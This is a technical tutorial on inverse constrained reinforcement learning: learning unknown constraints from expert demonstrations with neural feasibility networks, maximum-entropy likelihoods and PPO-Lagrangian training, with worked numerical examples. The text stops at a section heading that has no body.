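# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning with neural constraint networks

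## Learning an unknown constraint from demonstrations when the reward is known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an expert avoids from recordings of the expert's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward is often easy to write down, but the rules the agent must follow while pursuing it are not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Drivers keep a sensible gap without being able to state a formula for it. An ICRL method estimates the rule for this gap from the reward and recordings of the drivers' trips.

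Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to infer the constraint in environments with finitely many states and actions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to simulated robots with continuous states and actions. They represent the constraint with a neural network, the feasibility network ζ, which maps a state s and an action a to a value between 0 and 1 that is near 1 if the pair is allowed and near 0 if it is forbidden. The learned cost is 1 − ζ(s, a).

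### Rewards, costs and budgets

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a) at every step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, which is the number of steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states visited and actions taken, with the total discounted reward

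r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ).

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest expected total, J(π).

Another way to describe a policy is by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure ρ is the discounted frequency of each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1 over an endless run. The expected discounted total of any per-step quantity is its ρ-weighted sum over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ.

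A constrained Markov decision process keeps the same reward but adds a cost c(s, a) for each step and a budget α. The best policy maximizes J(π) among policies whose expected total discounted cost, Jᶜ(π), is at most α.

A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which limits the average cost over runs, so a single run may exceed the budget. For example, if stepping on a certain tile has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, and discounting is negligible, a policy may step on the tile in one run out of ten. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, under which the policy may never take a state-action pair with a non-zero cost. The sizes of the non-zero costs then no longer matter, and the cost function reduces to a set C of forbidden pairs.

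This works only if no cost is negative. Otherwise, a policy could offset the cost of a forbidden step with negative costs elsewhere and still average zero. Liu and colleagues include this requirement in their definition. Anwar and colleagues allow the cost to be any real number, although the learned cost, 1 − ζ, is never negative. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead require the constraint to hold at every step with probability 1, which is equivalent to zero average cost when costs are non-negative.

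Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, arguing that most safety rules and physical limits are of this kind. However, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that the agent may be very conservative if a single doubtful step makes a whole trajectory count as unsafe.

### What is given and what is wanted

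In the forward problem the cost is part of the input and the policy is the answer. ICRL turns this round. The inputs are

- a set D of trajectories sampled from an expert whose policy is optimal in the constrained process,
- the same process with the cost function removed, and
- the budget α.

The task is to find a cost function that, when added back to the process, gives it an optimal policy that generates the trajectories in D. With a zero budget, this means finding the forbidden set C. More than one cost function can produce this behaviour.

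The nominal environment is the process without the cost. In practice, it is a simulator that includes the reward but not the constraint. Scobee and Sastry describe one for cars in general, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits are constraints relative to the simulator, although one is legal and the other mechanical. The two kinds can't be distinguished from the recordings, but the distinction doesn't matter for training an agent to drive that car on that road.

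In a finite environment, adding a constraint means deleting actions: if the pair (s, a) is forbidden, the agent can no longer take action a in state s. This may leave some states with no actions at all. When transitions are deterministic, Scobee and Sastry therefore also delete every action that leads into such a state. These deletions may leave other states without actions, so they repeat the process until nothing changes. The resulting forbidden region can be larger than the set of pairs a person would list as dangerous. For example, if the only exit from a corridor leads into a forbidden pit, the corridor becomes forbidden too.

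### The lion on the bridge

Anwar and colleagues use a cartoon to explain how recordings of permitted behaviour can reveal a prohibition. An agent is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges on the way. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion there attacks anyone who tries to cross. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained in it takes the lower bridge and would be attacked in the real world. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge.

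Suppose the lower route takes 6 steps and the upper route takes 10, with a simulator reward of −1 per step and no discounting. The expert takes the upper route and collects −10, although the lower route would have given −6. An expert who maximizes reward would have taken the lower route if it were allowed, so it must contain at least one forbidden step.

By the same reasoning, any route that earns more than −10 must break the constraint somewhere. Every step on the expert's route is allowed, because the expert took it and the constraint is hard. Demonstrations give evidence of a constraint only where breaking it would have earned more reward. For example, a third crossing that takes 12 steps may be safe or may also have a lion, and the demonstrations contain no evidence either way, because an expert would avoid it in both cases.

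Even when an avoided route would have earned more reward, avoiding it is evidence only about the route as a whole. The route over the lower bridge has six steps and at least one of them is forbidden, but the four points lost by avoiding it do not show which. Scobee and Sastry credit Chou and colleagues (2018) with a procedural form of the same idea, which samples trajectories that outperform the demonstrations and then looks for the constraint among the features that appear in these trajectories but not in the demonstrations. In their view, that work lacked a principled way to rank the candidate constraints. They rank them with the maximum entropy model, which assumes that an expert produces a feasible trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so giving up a large reward is stronger evidence of a constraint than giving up a small one.

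The argument assumes that the expert is competent and is pursuing the known reward. Someone who takes the upper bridge out of habit, or for the view, also gives up four points, and we would then wrongly infer that a bridge is forbidden.

### Why the reward is taken as known

One reason to assume the reward is known is that demonstrations alone cannot determine both the reward and the constraint. The walk over the upper bridge fits an expert who minimizes time and is forbidden to use the lower bridge, but it fits equally well an expert who can go anywhere and gets a bonus for using the upper one. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that ICRL methods treat the reward as observable to narrow the problem. Some methods infer both at once, but this makes the ambiguity worse. One method they review, by Liu and Zhu, gets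 a unique constraint only by assuming that the reward and constraint functions are both linear in their parameters.

The other reason for assuming a known reward is practical. Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks combine "do this" with "do not do that", and that the first part is usually easy to encode. For a robot that has to reach a target, *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) suggests using the inverse of the distance to the target. The second part often goes unspoken. A person told to drive somewhere as fast as possible knows to stop at red lights anyway, but a reinforcement learner does not. If nobody can write the reward down, it can sometimes be learned beforehand. Scobee and Sastry learned one from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from how people walked around it.

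When the reward is taken as known, the learned constraint has to account for any of the expert's preferences that the reward omits. If the expert gives up reward for comfort or to reduce wear on a gearbox, the method can only treat the higher-reward behavior as forbidden.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which learns the constraints of a process whose reward is available, from the older and better-known inverse reinforcement learning, which learns the reward of an unconstrained process. Inverse reinforcement learning has its own ambiguity. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and therefore "explains" any demonstration. According to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), constraints can also be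 easier to interpret than a reward function and can express safety requirements more strictly.

Copying the expert would be simpler than either. Behaviour cloning, the most basic version, uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's action from the state, without a reward or constraint. Liu and colleagues note that errors accumulate, because a small error takes the copied policy to a state the expert never visited, where its next action is a worse guess. They also note that the policy is hard to move to an environment with different dynamics. In the cartoon, a cloned walker reproduces the route to the upper bridge. If it starts near the lower bridge, it has no relevant example to follow, whereas a planner with the map, the reward and the entry "lower bridge forbidden" can work out a new route.

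Papadopoulos and Vouros use the demonstrations to estimate which states are safe and feed that estimate directly into the values the agent uses to choose its actions, without trying to recover the constraint itself. This is reasonable when the only goal is a safe policy for one task, but it leaves no separate constraint to give to another agent.

### Forward and backward steps

Real environments offer many shortcuts, but the nominal policy uses only the best one, so the inference must proceed in rounds. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that seeks the shortest path across a grid, while the expert takes a detour.

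In the first round, the agent trains on the reward alone, with no constraint, and goes straight from start to goal. The method then marks a region on this path as infeasible because the expert never entered it.

In the second round, the agent trains again with that region closed and finds a new path that is shorter than the expert's. The method then closes a region on this path too. The rounds continue, keeping all earlier closures, until the agent's path matches the expert's.

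Suppose three bridges give routes of 6, 8 and 10 steps, and the expert takes the longest. In the first round the agent takes the 6-step route, which then closes. In the second it takes the 8-step route, which also closes. In the third the best remaining route is the expert's, so the process stops. The agent would never try a fourth route of 12 steps, because a shorter one is always open.

The method alternates between a forward step, which retrains the policy, and a backward step, which revises the constraint. In the version by Anwar and colleagues, the constraint tightens gradually because ζ gives graded scores rather than labeling pairs as allowed or forbidden. The forward step trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its expected learned cost within the budget. It does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that increases while the policy exceeds the budget.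 The backward step compares the new policy's trajectories with the expert's, lowering ζ on pairs that the policy visits more than the expert does and raising it on pairs that the expert visits more. Once the two occupancy measures agree, these updates cancel. Since retraining a policy takes far longer than updating the network, several backward updates follow each forward step.

The method learns from the agent's violations in the early rounds, so the agent has to cross the lion's bridge before the method can learn to forbid it. This is harmless in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues object that such exploration is unacceptable where safety is critical. They add that existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset avoid the exploration but still need recordings of behaviour that may have violated the constraint. Their method fits a local model of the dynamics to the expert's data and generates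 higher-reward alternatives within that model, so no one has to carry them out in the real world.

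## Maximum likelihood constraint inference with a neural feasibility network

To decide which pairs should get a low value of ζ, and how low, the method needs a model of how likely an expert is to produce a given trajectory under a given constraint. It can then look for the constraint that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Scobee and Sastry search a finite list of candidate constraints. Anwar and colleagues use the same likelihood but replace the search with gradient steps on a neural network.

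### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh care about when they choose a route. Drivers don't always take the best route, so a model that allows only the best one can't explain the recorded routes. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average mileage on each type of road. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, to avoid adding preferences beyond what the data require.

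In a deterministic environment, where each action leads to exactly one next state, this distribution has a simple form. With a parameter β for how closely the expert sticks to the reward, the probability of a feasible trajectory is

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z,  where Z = Σ exp(β r(τ)) over all feasible trajectories.

Infeasible trajectories have probability zero. Dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Feasible trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by exp(β). At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimizer.

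Suppose an expert chooses among three routes with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and β = 1. The exponentials of the rewards add up to Z = 30.19. The last column shows the case where route 1 is forbidden and Z falls to 10.11.

| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability, nothing forbidden | Probability, route 1 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

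The model assigns probabilities to whole routes rather than single turns. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A driver who picks at random at each fork takes the separate path half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under the maximum entropy model, each path has probability one third. This helps with inferring constraints because a route can't seem unusually rare, and so possibly forbidden, just because it has many forks.

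### The likelihood of the demonstrations

A constraint set C removes every trajectory that contains a forbidden pair. The remaining trajectories keep their odds relative to one another, and Z shrinks to Z(C), the sum over what is left. For N independent demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, the likelihood is

P(D | C) = Πᵢ exp(β r(τᵢ)) 𝟙_C(τᵢ) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where the indicator 𝟙_C(τ) is 1 if the trajectory avoids C and 0 if it does not.

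We want the reverse, the probability of each constraint given the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry assume that all candidate constraints are equally probable beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the constraint with the highest likelihood is also the most probable.

C enters the formula only through the indicator and Z(C). Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, spell out the consequences. If even one demonstration breaks C, the likelihood is zero, which is worse than having no constraint at all. If no demonstration breaks it, the numerator is the same for every candidate, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). They also show that

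Z(C) = Z₀ (1 − Φ),

where Z₀ is the partition function without C and Φ is the probability that an expert unaware of C would have broken it. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained expert would most probably have broken, among those that the real expert never broke.

Suppose the one recorded expert took route 2. Forbidding route 1 removes 0.665 of the probability and raises the likelihood of the demonstration from 0.245 to 0.731. Forbidding route 3 instead raises it only to 0.269, and forbidding route 2 reduces it to zero.

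More demonstrations quickly strengthen the evidence. If ten experts all took route 2, forbidding route 1 makes their demonstrations about 57,000 times more likely. A more competent expert also provides stronger evidence. At β = 2, forbidding route 1 raises the likelihood of a single demonstration from 0.117 to 0.881.

The formula assigns zero probability to any trajectory that violates a constraint, so if one driver in a thousand runs a red light, the likelihood of the correct rule is zero. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that otherwise it may learn a less restrictive one.

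### Scobee and Sastry's greedy search

If C could be any set of pairs, the search would always forbid everything the experts didn't do, including route 3 in the example. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the usual aim as the smallest set of constraints that maximizes the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry approximate this by adding one minimal constraint at a time. A minimal constraint forbids one state, one action wherever the agent takes it, or one feature, such as standing on a blue tile.

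Each round of their algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute the maximum entropy policy for the environment with the constraints found so far.
2. For every remaining candidate, compute the fraction of that policy's trajectories that would break it at least once.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks, and select the one with the largest fraction.
4. Check how much closer this constraint brings the model's trajectories to the demonstrations. If the improvement is below a threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and start again.

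The policy in step 1 comes from a calculation that runs backwards from the final step. With β absorbed into the reward and no discounting, the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The policy takes action a with probability exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel and leave exp(r(τ)) / exp(V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this cancellation to prove that Z equals exp(V(s₀)) when the starting state is fixed. In the three-route example V(s₀) is 3.41, the logarithm of 30.19.

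Step 2 adapts Ziebart and colleagues' forward pass, which computes how many times a trajectory visits each state on average. Scobee and Sastry's version counts each trajectory only the first time it violates a candidate constraint, because forbidding a tile removes a trajectory once, even if the trajectory crosses that tile five times.

The stopping rule in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The likelihood would work poorly here because it falls with every extra demonstration, even if each one is equally probable. When all the demonstrations follow route 2, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that route's probability, and it falls from 1.41 to 0.31 when route 1 becomes forbidden.

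Finding the best combination of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known efficient exact solution. But after i rounds, the greedy search is guaranteed to have removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i minimal constraints could remove. That is 75% for two constraints, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. The guarantee covers only the amount of probability removed, so the constraints found may not be the true ones.

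Scobee and Sastry tested the search on a nine-by-nine grid, with 100 simulated demonstrations of an agent trying to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The search found constraints of all three kinds, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely do. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the model could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false.

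Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into one-foot squares. The search did not mark every square that the obstacle covered, and it wrongly marked three others.

Maximum likelihood constraint inference also tends to select larger candidate regions because they block more trajectories, whether or not the expert is avoiding the whole region. Stocking and colleagues therefore recommend candidate regions of equal size in most cases.

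### Why the search needs a small, known environment

The backward and forward passes go through every state and action and need the probability of every transition. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) gives the computational complexity as order |S|²(|S| + |A|), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. When there are many more states than actions, doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by about eight.

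Stocking and colleagues divided the continuous states of a simulated pendulum into a grid of 100 cells, with ten intervals each for angle and speed. From the centre of each cell, they simulated each possible torque for a short time and recorded the cell where the pendulum ended up. They also recorded which candidate regions it passed through, so that the model would account for any constraint crossed between two cells. The search then inferred constraints accurately for this pendulum and for a more complex one with four state dimensions.

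Dividing the state space into a grid does not scale to robots. HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots that Anwar and colleagues use, has 18 state dimensions, so ten intervals per dimension would give 10¹⁸ cells. Building the grid also requires knowing the equations of motion or having a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating the partition function Z as the main computational challenge of maximum entropy methods in large or continuous environments. Computing Z exactly is practical only in small discrete environments and impossible when the dynamics are unknown.

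### Replacing the indicator with a network

A trajectory avoids C if every one of its steps does, so its indicator is the product of the indicators of its steps. Anwar and colleagues replace each of these with the output of the feasibility network:

ζ(τ) = Πₜ ζ(sₜ, aₜ).

The network's weights, θ, now take the place of the set C. For HalfCheetah a single hidden layer of 20 units is enough. The network can score any pair, including pairs that appear in no recording, so there is no list of candidates to search. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

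L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Z(θ),  with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ.

The integral replaces the sum because there are now infinitely many trajectories.

An indicator is either 0 or 1, but the network's sigmoid output is always strictly between them. A trajectory with ζ(τ) = 0.5 is half as likely as an equally rewarding one with ζ(τ) = 1. The product also becomes tiny on long trajectories. For example, a score of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives about 0.00004. If all trajectories have the same length, this does not harm the likelihood, because a factor common to all of them cancels against Z, but the likelihood then determines only relative scores.

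Liu and colleagues derive nearly the same model from a different starting point. They add log ζ to the reward as a barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as a step approaches the forbidden region. They weight this term by a factor also called β, which here balances reward against cost. This factor then multiplies both terms of their gradient.

### Deriving the gradient

The network learns by moving θ in the direction that increases L. We start by differentiating each part of L:

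∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇[β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − ∇log Z.

The reward doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument:

∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log ζ(τᵢ) − ∇Z / Z.

Inside Z, only ζ depends on θ:

∇Z / Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ∇ζ(τ) dτ.

The same rule for logarithms, read backwards, gives ∇ζ = ζ ∇log ζ. Substituting this and moving 1/Z inside the integral, we get

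∇Z / Z = ∫ [exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z] ∇log ζ(τ) dτ.

The expression in square brackets is the model's own probability for the trajectory τ under the current network, so the integral is an average over trajectories drawn from the model. This gives the final result:

∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log ζ(τᵢ) − E[∇log ζ(τ)], with τ drawn from the current constrained policy.

The left term is the average over the expert's trajectories, and the right term is the average over the policy's. Each log ζ(τ) is a sum over steps, which gives the pair-by-pair updates of the backward step. Z no longer has to be computed. Anwar and colleagues estimate the right term by running the policy in the simulator M times and averaging. They don't need a formula for the transitions, because the simulator produces only trajectories that its dynamics allow.

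Ziebart and colleagues learn a reward using a gradient with the same structure. It is the expert's average count of each feature, such as miles of highway, minus the learner's expected count. Because their reward is a weighted sum of features, the optimization is convex in a deterministic environment, and gradient steps can find the best weights, which is not guaranteed with a neural network.

### The gradient on three routes

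In the example where the expert takes route 2, if all three routes start with the same score, the policy takes routes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradient with respect to log ζ is −0.665 for route 1 and −0.090 for route 3. For route 2 it is 1 − 0.245 = +0.755, because the expert always takes that route and the policy only sometimes does. The first update therefore lowers the score of route 1, which the greedy search would forbid, more than that of route 3.

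Once route 1's score has fallen to a tenth of the other routes' scores, the policy takes route 1 with probability 0.166, and the downward push on it also shrinks to 0.166. The probability of route 2 is now 0.610 and will approach 0.731 as route 1's score goes to zero.

These numbers are approximate when they are estimated from sampled runs of the policy. If ten runs produce route 1 seven times, route 2 twice and route 3 once, the pushes are −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1. The chance that ten runs never take route 3 is about 39%, and in that case its score gets no direct push.

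The product over steps also helps locate the forbidden part of a route. Suppose routes 1 and 2 begin with the same step and then split, while route 3 is separate. The expert always takes the shared step and the policy takes it with probability 0.910, so the shared step's score gets a small upward push of 0.090. The step that belongs only to route 1 gets the full downward push of 0.665.

In a neural network, however, changing the score of one pair also changes the scores of similar pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that when the policy and the expert visit the same states, the conflicting updates can slow training and lead the network to misclassify safe states. They describe a remedy by Peng and Billard, who identify reliably infeasible data before training the classifier.

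### Where the practice departs from the derivation

The gradient requires trajectories sampled from a distribution in which ζ scales each trajectory's probability. But the policy that Anwar and colleagues train maximizes reward while keeping its expected cost below a very small budget. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly describes the trained policy as giving zero probability to any trajectory whose total learned cost exceeds a threshold. The two distributions agree when every score is 0 or 1, but they can differ greatly when some scores are in between.

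For example, suppose route 1 has a score of 0.5 and the other routes have a score of 1. In the derivation, the policy still takes route 1 with probability 0.498, so the gradient keeps pushing its score down strongly. Under a budget of 0.01, the policy may take route 1, which has a cost of 0.5, at most 2% of the time. The push is then at most 0.02, and the score may stay near 0.5 for a long time. The policy avoids the route even if its score stays there, but a middling score may mean that training stopped lowering it, so it shouldn't be read as a 50% chance that the route is safe.

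The model also assumes that the expert acts with some randomness, so its policy needs an entropy term of weight 1/β to match. Anwar and colleagues set this weight to zero in all their experiments, which corresponds to a perfect optimizer. In the example, such a policy would at first always take route 1, so route 1 would get a downward push of 1 and route 3 would get none.

### What the derivation assumes

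The likelihood and its gradient depend on four premises.

- The dynamics are deterministic. The exponential formula treats the expert as choosing among whole trajectories, which it can't do if chance decides part of the outcome. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) limits the formula to deterministic environments, and both Scobee and Sastry and Anwar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their methods.
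- The demonstrations are independent, which is why the likelihood is a product. Ten recordings of one driver on one commute count as ten pieces of evidence, although they may contain little more information than one. For hard constraints this doesn't change the ranking, since the smallest Z(C) wins for any N. It does make the expert average in the gradient less reliable than the number of recordings suggests.
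- The reward is known. It drops out of the expert's term, but it determines where the policy goes and therefore which scores fall.
- The constraint depends only on the current state and action, so the network can score each step separately. It can't learn that a driver may enter a street only after paying a toll, unless the state includes a record of the payment.

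## Retraining the policy under the learned constraint

The forward step trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its learned cost within the budget. Anwar and colleagues use the method from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), which replaces the limit on cost with a penalty subtracted from the reward.

### Putting a price on cost

The objective is

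min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  J(π) + (1/β) H(π) − λ (Jᶜ(π) − α).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy's distribution over trajectories. Anwar and colleagues add this term, which Tessler and colleagues do not have, to match the maximum entropy model. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. For any fixed λ, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the policy to maximize reward minus λ times cost, plus the entropy term.

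The minimization over λ sets the penalty weight on the constraint. If the policy is over budget, the bracketed term is positive, so increasing λ makes the expression smaller, and λ rises. If the policy is under budget, the term is negative and λ falls, but never below zero.

Suppose the network has learned to forbid the lion's bridge. The lower route has a reward of −6 and a cost of 1, while the upper route has a reward of −10 and no cost. The policy prefers the upper route when λ is above 4. Someone who knew this could fix λ at 5, but the threshold depends on the scale of the reward and on which other routes exist.

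Tessler and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a fixed penalty weight λ in experiments on simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, a fixed λ of 0.00001 left the torque at 40.8%. A fixed λ of 0.1 reduced it to 13.9%, but the reward fell from 2,462 to about zero. With an adaptive λ, the torque was 26.7%, slightly over the limit, and the reward was 1,547. For the robot Walker2d, however, the fixed λ of 0.1 met the limit with a reward of 824, while the adaptive λ ended just over the limit with a reward of 592.

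### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy network on batches of its own recent experience and limits how far each batch can change the policy. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost to this method, and each of its iterations has five steps.

1. **Rollouts.** Run the current policy in the nominal environment. At every step, record the state, the action, the reward r and the learned cost c = 1 − ζ(s, a).
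2. **Advantages.** Estimate how much more reward, and how much more cost, followed each action than the policy would normally get from that state. These are the reward advantage Aʳ and the cost advantage Aᶜ.
3. **Policy update.** Combine the two into A = Aʳ − λAᶜ and make actions with a positive A more probable and actions with a negative A less probable.
4. **Value update.** Improve the two networks that predict future reward and future cost.
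5. **Multiplier update.** Compare the policy's average cost with the budget and adjust λ.

Step 2 relies on two value networks, Vʳ for reward and Vᶜ for cost. The reward network's error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ Vʳ(sₜ₊₁) − Vʳ(sₜ),

which is positive if the step went better than predicted. The advantage adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

Aʳₜ = δₜ + γκ δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

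The parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the estimate relies on the network's prediction of everything after the next state, and at 1 it relies on the recorded outcome. The cost advantage uses the same formula with c and Vᶜ. (Papers usually call this parameter λ as well, but it has nothing to do with the multiplier.)

In step 3, let w be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

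min[ w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ],

where clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and λ is 6. Then A = 2 − 3 = −1, so the policy should take this action less often even though it earns more reward than usual. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops improving once the action's probability has fallen to 80% of its old value. Further reductions have to wait for new rollouts.

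Step 4 minimizes the squared difference between each network's prediction and the total that followed in the rollout. Tessler and colleagues instead train a single network on r − λc. The two methods are equivalent if the predictions are exact, because the value of r − λc is Vʳ − λVᶜ. Unlike the single network, the two separate networks do not go out of date when λ changes.

The rule for step 5 is

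λ ← max(0, λ + η (Jᶜ − α)),

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same rule and applies it after all the policy updates of a round.

The signs are easy to get wrong. The pseudocode in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds the cost advantage, as Aʳ + λAᶜ, and updates λ by minimizing λ times the excess cost. If λ is positive, the policy update rewards violations, and the λ update lowers λ when the cost is too high. The two reversed signs would cancel if λ were allowed to go negative. The paper's version for small grids correctly subtracts λc but still reverses the λ update, so that error remains.

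The PPO pseudocode also computes the excess from the average cost advantage, when it should use the total cost. A cost advantage measures how far an action's expected cost is from the policy's average, so advantages average about zero over the policy's own actions, however much cost the policy incurs. These errors are probably misprints rather than faults in the experiments, since the agents trained with the true constraint did learn to stay in the allowed region.

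### A numerical run of the multiplier

On the two bridges, let λ start at 1.0 with η = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Assume that there is no entropy bonus and that the policy retrains completely between updates of λ. The first policy takes the lower bridge at a cost of 1, so

λ = 1.0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.01) = 1.099.

After 31 such updates, λ is 4.069 and the policy switches to the upper bridge. Its cost is now zero, so each update lowers λ by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. After 70 of these updates, λ is just below 4 and the policy goes back to the lower bridge. One crossing there raises λ by 0.099, and the next 99 updates bring it back down.

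From then on the agent crosses the lion's bridge in one update out of every 100. Its average cost is 0.01, which equals the budget, but no single policy has that cost. Real training runs oscillate less regularly, because the policy changes gradually and λ changes with it. Still, Lagrangian methods are known for overshooting the budget and for depending heavily on the initial value of λ and its learning rate. The oscillation also affects the backward step, because the trajectories it receives depend on when in the cycle the forward step stops.

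The example also shows that, with a small budget, λ can rise much faster than it can fall. It falls by at most ηα per update, when the policy's cost is zero, but its rise has no such limit.

### Trajectory cost and per-step cost

There are two ways to extend the learned cost from one step to a whole trajectory. Anwar and colleagues use 1 − ζ(τ) in their objective, where ζ(τ) is the product of the step scores. The other way is to add up the step costs. The table compares them without discounting on a trajectory of 1,000 steps, the length of a HalfCheetah run.

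| Scores along the trajectory | 1 − ∏ζ | Σ(1 − ζ) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9999 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| All 0.9999, except one step at 0.01 | 0.991 | 1.09 |
| All 0.99 | 0.99996 | 10 |
| All 0.99, except one step at 0.01 | 0.9999996 | 10.98 |

When the scores on allowed steps are very close to 1, both measures clearly show a forbidden step. A score of 0.99 is not close enough, because the trajectory cost is then almost 1 even without a forbidden step. A forbidden step raises that cost by only 0.00004, but it raises the sum by 0.98.

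This saturation also removes most of the learning signal. If the policy replaces one step with a slightly safer one, the sum falls by the full improvement in that step's score. The trajectory cost falls by only about 0.00004 times that improvement, because the improvement is multiplied by the product of the other 999 scores. While the trajectory cost stays near 1, the multiplier λ rises by about η at every update, whether or not the policy is getting safer.

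With the same budget and no discounting, any policy that satisfies the sum constraint also satisfies the product constraint, because 1 − ∏ζ is never larger than Σ(1 − ζ). *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless describes the product form as the stricter of the two, on the grounds that a single score near zero pushes the whole cost to 1.

Discounting can reverse this order. With a discount factor of 0.99, a forbidden step 900 steps into the run adds only about 0.0001 to the discounted sum. If the budget is 0.01 and all other costs are zero, the agent can take one forbidden step in every run and stay within the budget, as long as the step comes after about step 460. The product isn't discounted, so that step would count in full.

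Anwar and colleagues probably used the sum to train the policy in their experiments, since their hyperparameters include a value network for cost and a discount factor for cost advantages, both of which need a cost that adds up step by step. Tessler and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this with the product in the objective. Their method handles constraints that are not sums by training the policy on a discounted sum as a guide, while updating λ with the original constraint as measured in complete runs. They prove that this reaches a policy within the budget if every local minimum of the guide also satisfies the original constraint. Here the guide would be Σγᵗ(1 − ζ) and the original constraint would be 1 − ∏ζ, so the policy would get a useful signal, but saturation would still affect the updates to λ.

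### Does the objective recover the maximum entropy policy?

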